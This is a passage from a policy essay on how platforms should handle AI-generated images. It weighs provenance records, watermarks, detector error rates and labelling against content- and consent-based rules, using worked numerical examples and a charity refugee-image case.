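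A signed C2PA history is much better evidence, if it survives. Taking a screenshot removes it, and so do most ways of uploading a file, so a missing record is not evidence either way, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a platform could deter people from removing the record only by treating its absence as suspicious. That would put everyone with an older camera under suspicion, because the first consumer camera to attach a record went on sale in October 2023. It would be hardest on people like Saeed Ismail in Gaza, whom strangers already took for a fake.

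An invisible watermark is a set of small changes to a picture's pixels that a matching program can read, often even after someone has altered the file. In October 2026 Google opened a public website that looks for its own watermark. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the site also covers tools from industry partners. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, counts four companies in all and warns that a scan that finds no watermark cannot prove that a person made the file. People who run open-source generators on their own machines can leave watermarks out. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture.

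These methods work only if platforms check for the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools, confirmed that 15 of them carried standard machine-readable signals, and posted the files. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day, from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read.

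Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a larger test earlier in 2026, with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Instagram may have improved since, but the two tests used different tools, and in the earlier one Meta's own generator did not seem to attach a C2PA record.

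Both tests were easy, since the testers posted untouched files and wanted the platforms to catch them. Labelling is less reliable outside such tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "war" and "flood" and found 43 deepfakes (in the broad legal sense, which includes realistic scenes and places) among 400 posts. Only 14 carried a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the true share of deepfakes that were labelled is probably lower, because the researchers could count only the fakes they recognised.

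When every mark is missing, a platform can use a detector, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a paper on one detection method, shows that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images found online, although developers often report high accuracy. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly alongside news events and false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the synthetic images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

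Some of that advantage comes from information about news events. Kimi K3, another general model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. Such information wouldn't help with a fake image of somebody's classmate.

Detectors also differ in what they label AI-generated. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial tools on 15 genuine news photographs from the Iran war. The tools labeled the photographs AI-generated 13% of the time overall, and the worst tool mislabeled six of the 15. The researchers then used AI to improve the lighting and blur the background in each photograph. Each tool labeled between 27% and 93% of these edited versions AI-generated. The tools may all have detected the editing but had different thresholds for labeling a picture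 AI-generated. The two that mislabeled none of the genuine photographs were also the worst at detecting pictures that AI had altered to change their meaning, and one of them detected only five of 15.

### What a fairly good detector would get wrong

Suppose users report 10,000 images to a platform, of which 2,000 are synthetic and 8,000 are photographs. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. It therefore flags 1,800 synthetic images and 400 photographs, and misses 200 synthetic images. Because photographs outnumber synthetic images four to one, nearly one in five of the 2,200 flagged images is a photograph, even though the detector wrongly flags only one photograph in twenty.

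Putting measured error rates into the same example changes the picture a good deal:

| Detector | Synthetic images caught, of 2,000 | Photographs wrongly flagged, of 8,000 | Share of flags that are photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| Average of ten visual detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 552 | 928 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 1,200 | 126 | 10% |

The benchmark is hard because many of its images had already passed as evidence for some claim. Young and colleagues guess that a good private detector might be about 95% accurate on undisguised images from familiar generators. So the accuracy assumed for the hypothetical detector is plausible for careless fakes but optimistic for the ones that matter most.

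Now suppose the platform has an ordinary rule against demeaning and exploitative images, that half of the photographs and half of the synthetic images break it, and that moderators apply it without mistakes. They judge every unflagged image by this rule. The platform can treat the 2,200 flagged images in one of three ways:

| Treatment of flagged images | Harmful images left up | Harmless images removed | Other errors |
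|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt them from the ordinary rule | 1,100 | 0 | Moderators remove 100 synthetic images that the exemption should have covered |
| Ban them | 0 | 1,100 | 100 harmless synthetic images escape the ban |
| Label them and leave them up | 1,100 | 0 | 400 photographs carry a false AI label, and 100 synthetic images stay up without one |

The 1,100 mistakes in each row are 900 synthetic images and 200 photographs. A perfect detector would reduce them only to 1,000, because the rule causes most of them. The platform accepts or rejects an image based only on whether it is synthetic, but in this example a synthetic image is as likely as a photograph to be harmful.

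The 200 photographs matter despite their small number. Under the exemption, the platform allows pictures that exploit or demean real people, some of whom may need help, because it wrongly treats those people as not real. Under the ban, it removes genuine pictures. In a war, these may include the only records of what happened to somebody, and Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* warns that people already dismiss genuine documentation of civilian harm as AI.

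The result changes if origin and harm are strongly correlated. Suppose the platform looks only at sexual images of recognisable people, and 95% of the flagged ones were posted without consent. Banning all 2,200 would then remove 110 images that the people shown had agreed to. Moderators judging each case would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time to do better, which is hard because they usually can't contact the person in the picture. So it is reasonable for the Oversight Board to want AI generation treated as a sign of missing consent in sexual images, but a general ban on synthetic images would be a bad rule.

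Each rule also rewards people for lying about origin. If synthetic images are exempt, somebody who posts a photograph of real abuse gains by making it look synthetic, perhaps by adding an AI company's logo. If synthetic images are banned or must be labelled, people who post them have a reason to remove any marks that identify them. Young and colleagues call attempts to pass off real images as synthetic, or synthetic ones as real, "reversal" attacks. In one such attack, somebody uses a generator to make a near copy of a genuine photograph, then uses a detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic to discredit the original.

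### Is origin easier to judge than the image?

Supporters of origin rules can accept most of this and still prefer them, because whether AI made a picture is a question of fact, while whether it demeans refugees is a matter of opinion on which a private company has no special authority. In the Scottish councillor case, nobody on the Oversight Board seriously doubted that the video was fake, yet its members disagreed about whether it was hate speech and what label it needed. Software can also check a signed record or a watermark before thousands of people have seen the picture, whereas a moderator who has to establish consent may need to find somebody who has left the platform.

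An origin test is fast only where a mark survives, and it is less certain that the test is clear. Rijsbosch and colleagues had three researchers sort 500 posts by whether they were generated or manipulated and whether they met the EU's definition of a deepfake. Even after several rounds of refining the instructions, the researchers' agreement on the main questions was only 0.59 to 0.69 for most of the posts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found videos that mixed real and generated parts especially hard to classify. If specialists with time to discuss each case disagree this much, a moderator with a few seconds will not find the question simple.

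Satire and art are the other common reason to treat synthetic images leniently. An exemption would let a satirist generate an image of a prime minister riding a snail without a moderator having to decide whether it was satire. But it would also protect the clips mocking the young Muslim health campaigner, and it would do nothing for a cartoonist who drew the prime minister in ink. A ban on synthetic images would remove the satirist's image while allowing the cartoonist's, even though both make the same joke. A rule that protects satire directly works better, although someone then has to decide what counts as satire.

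Rules about content and consent are slower to apply and less predictable, and moderators bring their politics to them. Meta's fear that strangers will make false reports against consenting adults is also reasonable. But under these rules moderators look for the wrong itself, so training, better reporting and appeals can reduce their mistakes. Training can't make up for a rule that has moderators check something else, such as an image's origin.

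Origin is more useful as evidence within such rules. Police can use it to decide whether to look for a child, provided they treat a doubtful image as real. It can shift the burden of proof when a sexual image shows a recognisable person, so that whoever posted it has to show consent. A platform can label a realistic picture of a public event, preferably with a note on what actually happened. Moderators reviewing stereotyped pictures can ignore origin.

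### When a label becomes an excuse

In the invented example, labelling leaves up as many harmful images as the exemption does. It looks like the moderate choice because it tells viewers the truth without removing anything, but a platform can also point to the label as proof that it has dealt with the complaint. Something similar happened when Meta let only adults see the sexualised fake of an Instagram user's friend. One public comment to the Oversight Board called such a response "a de facto dismissal" of the complaint about consent.

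Charity staff face the same temptation. After a meeting about how to word the AI notice, they may feel they have settled the ethics of the picture, when they have discussed only whether donors will be misled. A label can even make the next picture easier to publish, since nobody has to ask again what the woman in it is doing.

The remedy is to apply the label in addition to the ordinary rule, never in place of it. Moderators in the invented example would then remove every harmful image, flagged or not. The remaining mistakes would be 200 harmless photographs with a false AI label and 100 harmless synthetic images without one. The false labels would still hurt somebody like Ismail, who needs a way to contest them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a platform mislabels human-made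 work. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its own detection system added, but not one based on stronger signals such as a signed record. Although dishonest creators can use this option too, it lets honest ones quickly remove a label based only on a program's guess.

### Verdicts on the four appeals

The refugee appeal shows how badly an origin rule can miss. All four versions have the same high camera angle and the same helpless woman, so they share the fault of presenting refugees as people who only receive help. They differ in what else is wrong:

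| Version | What else is wrong | Under a ban on synthetic images | Under a labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed with consent | Nothing | Stays up | Stays up |
| Photographed without consent | The woman never agreed, and publication may endanger her | Stays up | Stays up |
| Generated and labelled | Nothing, unless a real woman happens to share the face | Comes down | Stays up |
| Generated and unlabelled | Donors wrongly believe that the charity photographed somebody | Comes down | Gets a label, if the platform notices |

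The photograph taken without consent is the worst of the four because it may harm a real woman, yet neither rule covers it. If the photographer's camera signs its files, the picture would even carry a signed record of its origin. An exemption for synthetic images would at least let moderators consider her complaint, but it would also rule out any objection to the two generated versions.

The unlabelled version comes next because it deceives donors, but only modestly. It is the only version that an origin test improves. If the generator's watermark survives the upload and the platform checks for it, donors will learn that the image is AI-generated, which the charity didn't disclose.

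A ban on AI-generated images would allow the photograph taken with consent and forbid the labelled picture, although refugees have the same complaint about both. To keep using such an image, the charity would have to photograph a real woman in the same pose, which would risk exposing her and improve nothing. A content rule would require the charity to change the pose in both.

If staff used AI to sharpen a blurred print in the consented version, the software might add a bruise or a torn sleeve that was never there, much as AI turned Pretti's phone into something people took for a weapon. The woman agreed to a picture of herself, so she should see the sharpened one before staff release it.

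Platforms need a proxy because they can't see how a picture came about, but the charity's staff know whether the woman exists, whether anybody asked her, which program they used and why they chose this picture over the others. A rule for charities can therefore skip the origin test and require staff to record these facts before they publish.
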